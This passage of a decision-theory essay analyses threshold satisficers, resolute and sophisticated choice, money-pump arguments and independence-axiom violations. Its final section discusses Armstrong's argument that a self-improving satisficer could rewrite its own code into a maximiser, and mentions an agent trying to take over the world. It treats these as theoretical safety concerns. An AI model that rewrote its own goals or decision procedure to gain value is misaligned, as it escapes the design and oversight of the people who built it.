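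Sophisticated Sally keeps separability. Given a list of plans, she would pick the one that refuses the 9, but in the game itself she may not expect to follow it. As Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, she can adopt only a plan she expects to follow, whereas a resolute agent makes its later choices fit the plan it has adopted. Resolute Sally therefore gives up separability. After a win, she has to take the 10 because of a losing branch she can no longer reach.

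McClennen's case for giving up separability is practical. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), another chapter of the book, he describes an entrepreneur who offers to act for a sophisticated agent in return for a modest fee. The agent accepts, even though it would do better in every event by acting for itself. The offer of 9.9 or 7.9 from Sally's second host works the same way, and Sally turns it down if she is resolute.

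McClennen's opponents answer that agents can make resolutions but can't carry them out, so an agent that tries to be resolute will behave like a naive one. If they are right, the plan to refuse the 9 was never available, and sophisticated Sally did nothing wrong by not choosing that plan.

### Why the target is safe

If the agent can carry out its resolutions, its loss by its own standard, min(t, V*) − min(t, W), is always zero. There are two cases:

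- **The best plan is worth at least t.** The agent adopts some plan worth at least t and carries it out. W is therefore at least t, and both terms equal t.
- **The best plan is worth less than t.** The fallback rule selects the plan with the highest expected value. The agent carries it out, so W equals V*.

The number of later choices makes no difference to a resolute agent, because it doesn't reconsider its plan at any of them. Even in the worst games for a sophisticated agent, such as the 1% chance of choosing between 9 and 900, a resolute agent expects its full target.

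### Taking 0 when 9 is on offer

Resolute choice guarantees only that the agent reaches the target. In the next tree, the agent tosses a fair coin, receiving 20 on heads and choosing between 9 and 0 on tails.

```
● ── heads (½) ──────────────────── 20
└─── tails (½) ── ■ ── take 9 ───── 9
                  └─── take 0 ───── 0
```

With t = 9, the plan to take the 9 is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 9 = 14.5, and the plan to take the 0 is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10. Both reach the target, so a resolute agent may adopt either. If it adopts the second plan and the coin lands tails, it gets 0 when it could have had 9.

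A sophisticated agent applies the threshold after tails, when only the 9 passes, so it takes the 9 and averages 14.5 under every tie rule. A naive agent does the same, even if it planned to take the 0, because it abandons that plan when it evaluates the two prizes.

| Agent | Sally's game | Sally's game with the 9.9 or 7.9 offer | 20 on heads, 9 or 0 on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, adverse ties | 8.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
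| Naive, random ties | 8.75 | 8.75 | 14.5 |
| Naive, plan-favouring ties | 9 | 9 | 14.5 |
| Sophisticated, adverse ties | 8.5 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Sophisticated, random ties | 8.75 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Sophisticated, plan-favouring ties | 9 | 9 | 14.5 |
| Resolute, worst acceptable plan | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Resolute, random acceptable plan | 9 | 9 | 12.25 |
| Resolute, best plan | 9 | 9 | 14.5 |

A resolute agent also has to break ties, but it does so between whole plans at the start. Sally's game has only one acceptable plan, with or without the offer, so all three resolute agents get 9.

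A sophisticated agent can average more than a resolute one only if the resolute agent reaches its target t, because if no plan reaches t, the resolute agent follows the best plan there is. But the difference between them can be large. For example, an agent with a target of 9 might have a 45% chance of getting 20 outright and otherwise choose between 20 and 0. A sophisticated agent gets 20 for certain. A resolute agent may plan to take the 0, because that plan's expected value is 0.45 × 20 = 9, which meets the target.

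Resolute choice doesn't rule out dominated plans either. Planning to take the 0 after tails never yields more than planning to take the 9, and it yields less if the coin lands tails. If heads offers a choice of 19 or 20, a resolute agent may plan to take 19 after heads and 0 after tails, which has an expected value of 9.5. That plan is statewise dominated, since planning to take 20 after heads and 9 after tails yields more however the coin lands.

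McClennen can fairly object that his resolute agent adopts the plan it judges best at the outset, and that nobody would call taking the 0 the best plan. But a threshold satisficer judges that plan to be as good as any other. It has no objection to the plan until the coin lands tails. It could then reach its target by taking the 9, but because it is resolute it takes the 0 and forgoes all nine paperclips.

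### Gustafsson's dilemma

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson examines the ways an agent might manage to be resolute and finds none of them convincing. Most of the argument is a dilemma. An agent that would rather abandon its plan can either stick to the plan against its preferences or change its preferences to suit the plan.

Gustafsson considers the first course irrational. A proper description of the outcomes includes everything the agent cares about, so an agent that prefers, all things considered, to abandon the plan has no further reason to keep to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing against one's preferences would "seem to defy the very notion of preference".

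The second course may protect the agent, but it doesn't justify the preferences that caused the problem. Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences is a further option that belongs in the decision tree and might have drawbacks. If the drawbacks are serious enough, the agent will reject that option and face its original problem again. He makes the same objection to the idea that adopting a plan leaves an agent unable to depart from it. Odysseus had two options, sailing past the Sirens tied up or untied, but an agent that has no way to bind itself has only the second.

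Perhaps the agent cares about keeping to its plans. Gustafsson discusses an example from the economist Mark Machina that seems to support caring about the past in this way. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Once Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat, apparently because of a branch of the decision tree that is now closed. Gustafsson's explanation is that she values fairness. Giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one, so the mother is still judging by outcomes. He sees no comparable reason to care about having made a plan, because whatever led the agent to adopt it no longer applies, and keeping to it for its own sake is like honouring a sunk cost.

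Even if Sally cared about keeping her plans, it might not help her. If she counts keeping a plan as a bonus of 0.01 paperclips, refusing the 9 after a win is worth 10.01 to her and accepting it is worth 9. Both reach her target, so she is still indifferent. If she counts breaking a plan as a cost of 0.01, the 9 is worth 8.99 and she refuses it. In the tree with the 0, that cost would have to be more than 9 before she preferred to take nothing.

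### McClennen's reply

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) argues that a resolute agent does what it most prefers at the moment of choice. It goes against only the preferences it would have if it considered the outcomes apart from their context. An agent can rank two outcomes one way in the abstract and the other way as steps in a plan.

Preferences that depend on context are often criticized, and McClennen accepts that some of them deserve it, citing experiments in which people's choices change with the way a question is framed. But he suggests that in some situations such preferences are useful, and therefore rational. He and Gustafsson disagree about what counts as a good reason for a preference. Gustafsson thinks an agent must be able to defend its preference at the time of choice by pointing to what it can still get. McClennen thinks the agent can also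 appeal to the benefits of being the kind of agent that has such preferences.

In Lotito's account, McClennen explains why the later self would go along with the plan by comparing the earlier and later selves to parties to a bargain. The later self can be expected to keep the bargain if breaking it would leave both worse off.

Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, illustrates this with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut. The numbers measure how much she likes each result, first when she makes the plan and then when she has to carry it out.

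| Result | Irene when she plans | Irene when she has to diet |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks to the diet | 5 | 3 |
| Has her jaw wired shut | 4 | 1 |
| Abandons the diet | 1 | 5 |

A sophisticated Irene knows that she would abandon the diet, so she goes to the dentist and gets 4 and 1. A resolute Irene sticks to the diet and gets 5 and 3, which is better at both times. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief at having escaped the dentist could keep her on the diet.

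Gustafsson rejects this kind of argument. When Irene has to diet, her jaw isn't wired, and she can either diet, which is worth 3, or give up, which is worth 5. Having the dentist wire her jaw was the alternative when she made the plan, but it no longer is. This seems right if Irene diets only once. If she expects to diet again, giving up now might lead her to choose the dentist next time, which would give her a reason to persist now.

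### Does the dilemma apply to a satisficer?

Sally doesn't act against a preference when she refuses the 9, because after a win she is indifferent between 9 and 10. She doesn't need to change her preferences either. Opponents who say that agents can't carry out resolutions also have a weaker case here. They assume that at each point an agent does what it would do if it were starting afresh there, but in that situation Sally might well take the 10.

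In general, following a plan requires a threshold satisficer to act against its preferences only when the planned action is worth less than t and a better one is available. This never happens under the best plan, because no better continuation exists at any point the plan reaches. An agent that starts with the best plan will therefore never face Gustafsson's dilemma, however resolute it is.

The plan to take the 0 does have this problem. After tails, the agent strictly prefers the 9, so it must either act against that preference or acquire a new one. McClennen's reply doesn't help much here, since a preference for taking the 0 because it was in the plan lowers the agent's average from 14.5 to 10. The bargain between selves also fails, because the earlier self was just as happy with the plan to take the 9. If the later self breaks the resolution, the earlier self loses nothing and the later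 self gains nine paperclips. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* defends resolute choice as the ordinary practice of honouring a commitment that was best overall when one made it, even if keeping it has since become disadvantageous. That defence doesn't cover taking the 0, which was never part of the best plan.

The bargain also gives Sally less reason than it gives Irene to keep to her plan. Suppose Sally has turned down the offer, which pays 9.9 if she wins and 7.9 if she loses, and she wins. The 10 she planned on, the 9 in front of her and the 9.9 she turned down are all equally good to her now, so she has no cause for gratitude or relief. She would have regretted taking the offer only if she had lost, because she would have received 7.9 instead of 8. But her plan depends on a choice she makes only after a win, when she has nothing to gain or lose by keeping to it.

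### How much resolve is enough

Gustafsson discusses a weaker form of resolve that fits this situation. He calls it the Conservative Approach and traces it to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do something else. For a threshold satisficer, this amounts to the plan-favouring tie rule.

Under this policy, Sally refuses the 9 and her game is worth 9. In the other tree, an agent that had planned to take the 0 switches to the 9 after tails because it prefers it, and averages 14.5. The policy matches resolute choice in the first game and sophisticated choice in the second, because an agent with this tie rule never averages less than its plan is worth.

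Gustafsson objects to treating the Conservative Approach as a requirement of rationality. He can't see what would be irrational about an agent dropping a plan it doesn't prefer to the alternative, especially when the reason for adopting the plan has gone. He has a point about Sally, since her reason for refusing the 9 disappears once she has won, and it would be odd to call her irrational for taking it.

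But even if not taking the 10 wouldn't be irrational, Sally needs only to be the sort of agent who in fact takes it, and to know this about herself when she decides whether to play. Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz emphasizes this expectation, and that it is unclear whether Rabinowicz thinks an agent must follow the policy.

Rabinowicz (1995) argues more broadly in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* that foresight and resolve are compatible. His "wise" chooser predicts its later choices, as a sophisticated agent does, but can also adjust its preferences to fit its plan. To allow both, Rabinowicz gives up separability of preferences and the assumption that a choice in a tree is equivalent to a choice from a list of plans. Sally can combine foresight and resolve with fewer changes, since she can keep her preferences as they are and use her plan only to break ties.

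Agents of other kinds often need much more resolve. In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), someone plans to stream one episode of a television show during a coffee break, watches it, and then prefers to watch another. Keeping to the plan means giving up something they now want, as it does for Hammond's potential addict. Lotito notes in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that a resolute version of the addict would start and then stop, despite strongly preferring to continue. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the plan would not help either of them.

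This much resolve is enough for a threshold satisficer with a suitable plan to avoid the whole loss, by the agent's own standard. An updateless satisficer, which keeps judging plans from the standpoint of the start, departs further from the original agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions an argument by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld that also depends on later choices between equally good options. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) identifies how one models those choices as the critical issue in that debate. In Sally's case, the modeling determines whether the result is 8.5 or 9.

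A plan that was good enough at the start can stop being good enough after bad luck. Suppose Sally first tosses a coin that pays 20 on tails and sends her to her usual game on heads. The plan to accept the 9 if she wins that game is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × 8.5 = 14.25, well above her target, so she may adopt it. After heads, the plan is worth only 8.5. If she wins and breaks the tie in favour of this plan, she takes the 9 and ends up half a paperclip worse off than she was after heads.

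She can avoid this by reconsidering after heads and switching to the plan to refuse the 9. That plan is worth 9 from that point. Or, when several plans reach her target at the start, she can choose the one with the highest expected value, which remains the best plan however the coins land.

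## Do money-pump arguments show that the agent is irrational?

Philosophers often test preferences by asking whether someone could exploit an agent that has them. The usual test is a money pump, and *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) defines this as a situation where an agent gives up, for no gain, what it could have kept for free. Sally does this when she takes the second host's offer of 9.9 or 7.9 paperclips. She could have played, refused the 9 and received 10 or 8, which is a tenth of a paperclip more however the coin lands.

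It doesn't follow that her preferences are irrational. They would be flawed if they required her to take the offer, but they also permit her to refuse the 9 after a win. If she expects to refuse it, she turns the offer down.

### Does one bad trade count?

In the LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (March 8, 2026; first titled *On Independence Axiom*), Ihor Kendiukhov originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. He had in mind an adversary who charges a small fee to switch plans before a coin toss and another to switch back after it. A sophisticated agent never pays both fees, because it doesn't adopt a plan that it will later abandon.

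Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that the usual definition is broader. It covers any agent that knows in advance what decisions it will face and still ends up "paying for something they could have kept for free", even in a single trade. Kendiukhov agreed and updated the post to note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

By Thornley's definition, the offer of 9.9 or 7.9 is a money pump for sophisticated Sally. The narrower kind of money pump, which takes two trades, works on naive Sally if she breaks ties adversely. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays 9.1 if she wins and 8.1 if she loses. The host offers to exchange it for one that pays 9.9 or 7.9. After the toss, he will also let her swap her prize for 9 if she has won or 8 if she has lost. She takes the new ticket, planning to keep the 9.9 if she wins. But after a win, 9 is good enough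 and she swaps the 9.9 for it. After a loss, she swaps the 7.9 for 8. She ends up with 9 or 8, when her original ticket would have paid 9.1 or 8.1.

A sophisticated agent can reply, as Rabinowicz (1995) spells out in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, that it has no reason to regret passing up the plan that would have been better in every state, because that plan wasn't feasible. This is a fair answer from an agent that would strictly prefer to abandon the plan halfway. The reply sounds weaker coming from Sally, because nothing in her preferences stops her from taking the 10.

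### Which violations does she commit?

Gustafsson sorts violations of the independence axiom by how an agent ranks two lotteries, A and B, on their own and when each is mixed with the same third lottery, C.

| Type | A and B on their own | A and B mixed with C | Does a threshold satisficer do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers A | Prefers the mixture with B | Never |
| 2 | Prefers A | Indifferent | Yes, if both mixtures reach t |
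| 3 | Prefers A | Can't rank them | Never |
| 4 | Indifferent | Prefers the mixture with A | Yes, if A and B both reach t but the mixture with B doesn't |
| 5 | Indifferent | Can't rank them | Never |
| 6 | Can't rank them | Prefers the mixture with A | Never |
| 7 | Can't rank them | Indifferent | Never |

A threshold satisficer can rank any two lotteries, which rules out types 3, 5, 6 and 7. It also avoids type 1, a strict reversal, because capping two expected values at t can't reverse their order. That leaves types 2 and 4, both of which involve a tie. Sally's original game is type 4 because she is indifferent between 10 and 9, but prefers an even chance of 10 or 8 to an even chance of 9 or 8. The version where losing pays 12 and winning gives her a choice between 8 and 6 is type 2.

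The distinction matters because Gustafsson's argument against type 1 assumes much less than his arguments against the others. The first of its two premises, the Principle of Prospect Guidance, is that an agent never follows a plan when another available plan leads to a lottery it prefers. The second, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, is that there is no possible situation in which rational preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality.

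Suppose an agent with type 1 preferences will face a choice between A and B with some probability, and otherwise get C. If it would choose A, then before the chance event it is following a plan that it ranks below the plan to choose B. If it would choose B, then it would act against its preference for A over B when making the choice. Either way, it violates Prospect Guidance.

A threshold satisficer can always avoid passing up an available plan that it prefers. Whenever it strictly prefers one plan to another, the preferred plan has the higher expected value, so it would avoid this by choosing as a maximiser would at every choice point.

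The way Sally breaks ties may still violate Prospect Guidance. Under the adverse rule she will take the 9 after a win, although before the toss she prefers the plan to refuse it. If that plan counts as available, the principle implies that her conduct is irrational, but not that her preferences are. Gustafsson seems more lenient in his later book, *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he sees nothing irrational in dropping a plan that one doesn't prefer to the alternative.

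### The Allais preferences

Gustafsson also argues against an eighth pattern, in which an agent prefers A to B when each is mixed with C, but B to A when each is mixed with D. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais.

| Gamble | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million | $1.39 million |
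| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | $110,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 | $500,000 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Yet the two pairs differ only in the outcome assigned to the last 89% of the probability, and that outcome is the same for both gambles in each pair.

In Gustafsson's argument, a fair coin decides which pair of gambles the agent chooses from. On heads, it can have gamble 2, or gamble 1 minus a dollar. On tails, it can have gamble 3, or gamble 4 minus a dollar. An agent with strong enough Allais preferences gives up the dollar in both cases. Overall, it has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus the dollar in every case. Choosing gambles 2 and 3 would have given it the same chances and let it keep the dollar.

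This argument needs two more premises. One is that a strict preference remains if the preferred lottery becomes slightly worse (Continuity of Strict Preference). The other is that a rational agent prefers one lottery to another if every outcome of the first is better than an equally likely outcome of the second (a weak dominance principle).

A threshold satisficer never has Allais preferences, because it can't prefer gamble 1 to a gamble with a higher expected value. But it can act as if it had them. With a target of $400,000, gambles 1 and 2 are both good enough, so it may take the certain million. Of the other two, only gamble 4 is good enough, so it takes that one. An observer who saw only these choices could easily mistake the tie between gambles 1 and 2 for a preference. The agent could even give up the dollar on both sides of the coin, but it wouldn't mind, since its expected value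 would still be close to $750,000.

### How Gustafsson turns a tie into a reversal

Gustafsson argues against types 2 and 4 by trying to show that an agent with either kind of preference must also have type 1 preferences. For this he needs Continuity of Strict Preference, Transitivity and a stronger dominance principle, which requires only that at least one outcome be better and none be worse.

Take the type 2 case, where losing pays 12 and Sally can have 8 or 6 if she wins.

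1. She prefers 8 to 6, so by Continuity she also prefers a slightly smaller prize, say 7.9, to 6.
2. By the strong dominance principle, she prefers an even chance of 8 or 12 to an even chance of 7.9 or 12.
3. She is indifferent between the chance of 8 or 12 and the chance of 6 or 12. By Transitivity, she prefers 6 or 12 to 7.9 or 12.
4. So she prefers 7.9 to 6 on their own, but the mixture with 6 to the mixture with 7.9. This is a type 1 reversal.

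Sally rejects the second step. The two lotteries are worth 10 and 9.95, and both are good enough for her, so the improvement from 7.9 to 8 makes no difference.

In the type 4 case, losing pays 8 and she can have 10 or 9 if she wins.

1. She prefers 10 or 8 to 9 or 8. By Continuity, she still prefers the first lottery when both its prizes are slightly smaller, say 9.9 or 7.9.
2. She prefers 10 to 9.9. Since she is indifferent between 10 and 9, she prefers 9 to 9.9.
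3. By dominance, she prefers 9.9 or 8 to 9.9 or 7.9, and therefore to 9 or 8.
4. So she prefers 9 to 9.9 on their own, but the mixture with 9.9 to the mixture with 9.

Here Sally again rejects the second step, because she doesn't prefer 10 to 9.9. She certainly doesn't prefer 9 to 9.9.

Gustafsson could object that the first step was supposed to replace each prize with one that Sally likes less, and she doesn't like 9.9 less than 10. But she likes a prize less than 10 only if it is below 9. If he replaces the 10 with something below 9 and the 8 with something below 8, the average falls below 8.5, and she no longer prefers the result to 9 or 8. The first step then fails, so the argument never reaches the second. Any reduction from ten paperclips either doesn't matter to Sally or takes away more than the whole extra paperclip.

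Sally obeys the weak dominance principle. If she likes every outcome of one lottery less than its counterpart in another, all the outcomes in the first must be below her target, and so must their average. The second lottery has a higher average, so she strictly prefers it. She disregards improvements only when the average or some outcomes are already good enough.

### Cancelling Utility Theory

Gustafsson needs the extra premises because an agent can avoid type 1 and Allais-type preferences without maximising expected utility. He demonstrates this with an invented example, Cancelling Utility Theory. In this theory, every outcome is good, neutral or cancelling. If G(X) is the probability that lottery X gives a good outcome and C(X) the probability that it gives a cancelling one, the value of the lottery is

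V(X) = max{G(X) − C(X), 0}.

An agent following the theory prefers a certain good outcome, worth 1, to a certain neutral one, worth 0. If each is mixed evenly with an outcome worth −1, the mixture with the good outcome is worth ½ − ½ = 0. The mixture with the neutral outcome would be worth 0 − ½ = −½, but the formula raises this to 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two mixtures, which is a violation of type 2.

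The theory also produces type 4 violations. A neutral outcome and a cancelling outcome are both worth 0 on their own. When each is mixed evenly with a good outcome, the mixture with the neutral outcome is worth ½, but the mixture with the cancelling outcome is still worth 0.

If a good outcome scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a cancelling one −1, the formula becomes max(E[u], 0), so the agent treats all lotteries with an expected value of 0 or less as equally good. Similarly, the satisficer, whose formula is min(E[u], t), treats all lotteries with an expected value of t or more as equally good.

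Gustafsson calls his theory implausible and uses it only as a counterexample. The threshold satisficer could also serve as one. Its ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous, and it never reverses a strict preference, yet it doesn't maximise expected utility. Its motive is also more natural, since many people think one can have enough, while hardly anyone thinks that a lottery with equal chances of a good outcome and one that cancels it can't get worse.

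### The same complaint without a tree

Sally rejects the premise that improving an outcome always improves the lottery, but that premise is not about sequences of choices. An exploiter can also take advantage of her with a single request. If she has 12 paperclips and the host asks for three in return for nothing, she has no preference against handing them over, though she would refuse to give up a fourth.

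A defender of the satisficer can question the strong dominance principle. Gustafsson says that even people who dislike risk should accept it, because the better lottery is no more likely to give them something they don't want. This doesn't address Sally, whose indifference has nothing to do with risk. On their own, she ranks 9 paperclips and a million equally, and 8.1 above 8, so the principle requires her to prefer an even chance of 9 or 8.1 to an even chance of a million or 8. But the first lottery has an expected value of 8.55, which misses her target, while the second exceeds it by almost half a million. Her defender can say that she is right to choose the second, and that the principle wrongly takes for granted that prizes she finds equally good on their own remain equally good as parts of a lottery.

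A critic can avoid this reply by counting paperclips and ignoring how Sally ranks them. An even chance of 10.2 or 8.2 paperclips gives her more than an even chance of 10.1 or 8.1 however the coin lands, yet she doesn't care which gamble she gets. She can't say that paperclips above the target are worthless, because she counts on them to make up for a bad branch. If they were worthless to her, she would be a capped maximiser and satisfy independence.

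The defender's remaining answer is that Sally wants her expected total to be high enough, and it is high enough in both lotteries. A money pump probably can't settle this disagreement, because critics who find her indifference absurd can already object to it in a single choice, and people who find it reasonable will reject the premise that Gustafsson needs to construct the reversal.

Some defences of independence violations don't apply to the satisficer. Bradley and Stefánsson defend people who value fairness or dislike unknown odds, arguing that a chance of getting something can matter in itself. On this view, Machina's mother can be right to toss a coin for the treat, because giving each child a half-chance may be better than giving one of them the treat for certain. Such attitudes can justify violating Reduction or Consequentialism. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that a sophisticated agent's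 violation of independence is justified only if one of these assumptions fails. Sally's preferences satisfy both. She could give up Consequentialism in her choices by using her plan to break ties, but she would do so to reach her target, not because she values chances for their own sake.

### Swapping one good prize for another

Some philosophers deny that a sure loss is a sign of irrationality. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* addresses this objection with Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 argument, which aims to show that agents who violate independence are incoherent whether or not they lose anything.

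Seidenfeld's argument relies on dynamic substitution, the principle that swapping an option in a plan for an equally good one, at some later choice point, doesn't affect whether the agent may rationally choose the plan. Sally violates this principle. If the only prize for winning is 10, her game is worth 9, and she plays it even when the host offers her a certain 8.7 to stay out. After a win, she would find a 9 just as good as the 10. But if the host replaces the 10 with a 9, the game is worth 8.5 and she stays out.

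McClennen objected that this begs the question, because an agent that violates independence already denies that it can swap equally good prizes within a lottery, and so has no reason to accept the same swap within a plan. Seidenfeld replied with a proof that sophisticated agents are committed to the principle, which Rabinowicz quotes and criticizes. Here is the proof applied to Sally, with a guaranteed 8 as the alternative to playing.

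1. After a win, 9 and 10 are equally good, so she may choose either.
2. The plan to play and take the 9 and the plan to play and take the 10 differ only at that point. By backward induction, both are admissible at the start, and leaving with 8 isn't.
3. The agent's choices always reflect one fixed ranking of plans. Two plans that are admissible in the same choice must therefore rank equally, so the swap makes no difference.

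Rabinowicz considers three ways of handling the tie after a win, and the proof fails under each. In the first, the agent follows its plan unless it has a reason to deviate, as it does under the plan-favouring tie rule. Sally could then carry out either plan, but only the plan to take the 10 is admissible, because it is worth 9 and the other is worth 8.5, so the proof's second step is wrong.

In the second case, the agent treats the two options as equally likely, so it can't count on carrying out either plan. At the start, Sally can decide only to play and then take one prize or the other, so neither complete plan is admissible and the second step fails again.

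The third counts a plan as feasible if the agent might follow it, and values it at what the agent can expect after starting on it. If Sally is equally likely to take either prize, both plans are worth 8.75, so both are admissible and the second step holds. But the third step fails, because the proof relies on a fixed ranking of plans and a plan's value now depends on which other plans are available. Suppose staying out pays 8.6. Sally plays when both prizes are on offer. If the 10 is removed, the plan to take the 9 is worth only 8.5, so she stays out. If the 9 is removed instead, the plan to take the 10 is worth 9.

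The second step also fails under the adverse rule. If Sally is certain to take the 9, the plan to take the 10 isn't feasible, so only one of the two plans is admissible.

The debate resumed in 2000. Seidenfeld (2000), in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, considers an agent that is indifferent between a and b but prefers an even mixture of b with f to an even mixture of a with f. Sally's preferences fit this pattern, with 9 for a, 10 for b and 8 for f. He argues that if such an agent uses backward induction, its indifference can't be stable, because its preference between a and b must change at some choice points. He had meant his proof to apply only to agents with stable preferences. Rabinowicz (2000) responded by clarifying what it means for preferences to be stable.

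Seidenfeld (2000) replies again in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*. He constructs two options that are called off if some event doesn't occur. Both are admissible in the same sequential decision, although the agent strictly prefers one of them.

Whether Sally's indifference is stable depends on what counts as a preference. If she always takes the 10 after a win because her plan requires it, she acts at that point as though she preferred it to the 9. But she would be just as content with the 9, and she ranks options by min(E[u], 9) both before and after the toss. If that ranking counts as her preferences, they are stable, and she uses her plan only to choose between two equally good prizes. An option can still be admissible for her after a win and dispreferred before the toss, but this is part of her violation of independence, not a separate fault.

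### A money pump with a weaker assumption

Many money-pump arguments assume that the agent expects to choose rationally at every later point, even at points it could reach only by first choosing irrationally. Critics of backward induction ask why an agent should trust itself to choose rationally after such a lapse. Elga and Gustafsson avoid this assumption in an argument against agents who care whether they know the odds.

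A fair coin is tossed, and a ball is drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a bet on heads to a bet on red, and a bet on tails to a bet on black. Before it bets, someone will tell it whether the coin and the ball match, where a match is heads and red or tails and black.

If they match, the bets on heads and red pay the same, as do the bets on tails and black, so the agent no longer prefers either coin bet. If they don't match, heads pays the same as black and tails pays the same as red, so the agent can prefer heads to red only if it also prefers black to tails. At least one of its two original preferences therefore disappears whatever it learns. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal, meaning that the agent prefers X to Y now but knows it will find Y at least as good as X whatever it learns.

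Sally knows all her odds, so this route doesn't apply to her, but she still has an anticipated reversal. Let X give her 10 if she wins the toss and 8 if she loses, and let Y give her 9 if she wins and 8 if she loses. Before the toss, she prefers X. After a win, she is indifferent between 10 and 9, and after a loss, both options give 8. So whether she wins or loses, she will then consider Y at least as good as X.

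At the next stage, the agent gets a slightly worse version of X. For Sally, this could be a ticket that pays 9.9 after a win and 7.9 after a loss. She can leave at once with a ticket that pays 9.8 or 7.8 instead, which amounts to paying 0.1. Or she can wait for the toss and then either keep her prize or swap it for Y's prize, which is 9 after a win and 8 after a loss.

Elga and Gustafsson argue that waiting can't be rational for their agent. If it were, the agent could reach the later choices without having acted irrationally, so it would choose rationally there too. It would then swap, because it would strictly prefer Y to the worse version of X in both cases. But it prefers paying the 0.1 to ending up with Y. So it pays, although it could have kept its ticket for free by declining every offer.

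The argument doesn't apply to Sally as it stands. Elga and Gustafsson assume that an agent always prefers an option to a slightly worse version of it, but Sally doesn't prefer 10 to 9.9. She does strictly prefer 8 to 7.9 after a loss, but after a win, 9 and 9.9 are both good enough for her. Her choices depend on her rule for breaking ties.

| Tie rule | Value of waiting | Value of paying now | What Sally does |
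|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 8.5 | 8.8 | Pays |
| Random | 8.725 | 8.8 | Pays |
| Plan-favouring | 8.95 | 8.8 | Waits |

The weaker assumption about later rationality makes no difference here. Even if Sally is sure she will choose rationally after a win, she can't tell from her preferences whether that means keeping the 9.9 or taking the 9.

Elga and Gustafsson exclude agents for whom ambiguity only breaks ties between otherwise equal options, since such agents can behave just like expected-utility maximisers. Similarly, a money-pump argument of this kind would not apply to a satisficer that always favours the best plan, because its choices never differ from a maximiser's. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that exploitability isn't enough to prove irrationality. Anyone who infers irrationality from exploitability has to answer many existing objections to that inference and show that agents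 with suitable preferences can avoid the money pumps.

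## What would the agent have to change about itself to avoid the loss?

So far, Sally has had to play her game as the agent she is. A program that can edit its own code has another option. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that a self-improving satisficer has an extremely easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. If U is the quantity the agent cares about, the argument rests on this inequality:

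E[U if the agent is a maximiser] ≥ E[U if the agent is a satisficer].

A satisficer sometimes passes over the decision with the highest expected U, which a maximiser would always make. It could avoid this loss by rewriting itself as a maximiser. If rewriting is simple, this is also easier than carrying out a complicated strategy for reaching its target, because it can leave the strategy to the maximiser. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless very well programmed criteria rule out every variant of this trick.

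BruceyB invented Sally's game to answer a reader who asked why a satisficer would need to rewrite itself when it could act like a maximiser. If Sally expects to take the 9 after a win, rewriting herself as a maximiser raises the game's value from 8.5 to her target of 9.

The inequality has one exception, which Armstrong mentions in passing. Other agents might penalise the agent specifically for being a maximiser. If the host takes 0.6 paperclips from any maximiser who comes on stage, a rewritten Sally expects only 8.4, so she does better to stay as she is. A reader of the post described a less contrived case, in which an agent that tries to take over the world provokes opposition and may be defeated, while one with modest demands is more likely to have them met.

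Another reader doubted that the inequality held in general, since a cautious agent might refuse lottery tickets that a maximiser would buy. The reply was that a satisficer can be more risk-averse, but that this makes it worse at maximising expected utility, which is all the inequality compares.

### Who has a reason to rewrite?

A satisficer wants an expected total of at least t, not the highest one possible, so the inequality alone gives it no reason to change. If it rewrites itself at the start of a decision tree, without losing any value by doing so, it can expect V*, the value of the best plan it could commit to. If it stays as it is, it can expect W. It ranks these options at min(t, V*) and min(t, W), so it strictly prefers to rewrite itself exactly when it would otherwise make a loss by its own standard.

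One of Armstrong's readers raised this objection by asking whether the agent would be satisfied to remain a satisficer if being one already had a high enough expected utility. The reply was that becoming a maximiser would in itself meet the agent's requirement, while remaining a satisficer might not. If remaining one always did, the agent would be content to stay as it was and never get anything done.

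The last part of this reply doesn't fit an agent that plans ahead, because W already includes the results of everything the agent expects to do. Suppose Sally gets 9 instead of 8 if she loses the toss. She then expects at least 9 however she breaks ties, so rewriting herself would gain her nothing she cares about. But she still has to play the game to collect her prize.

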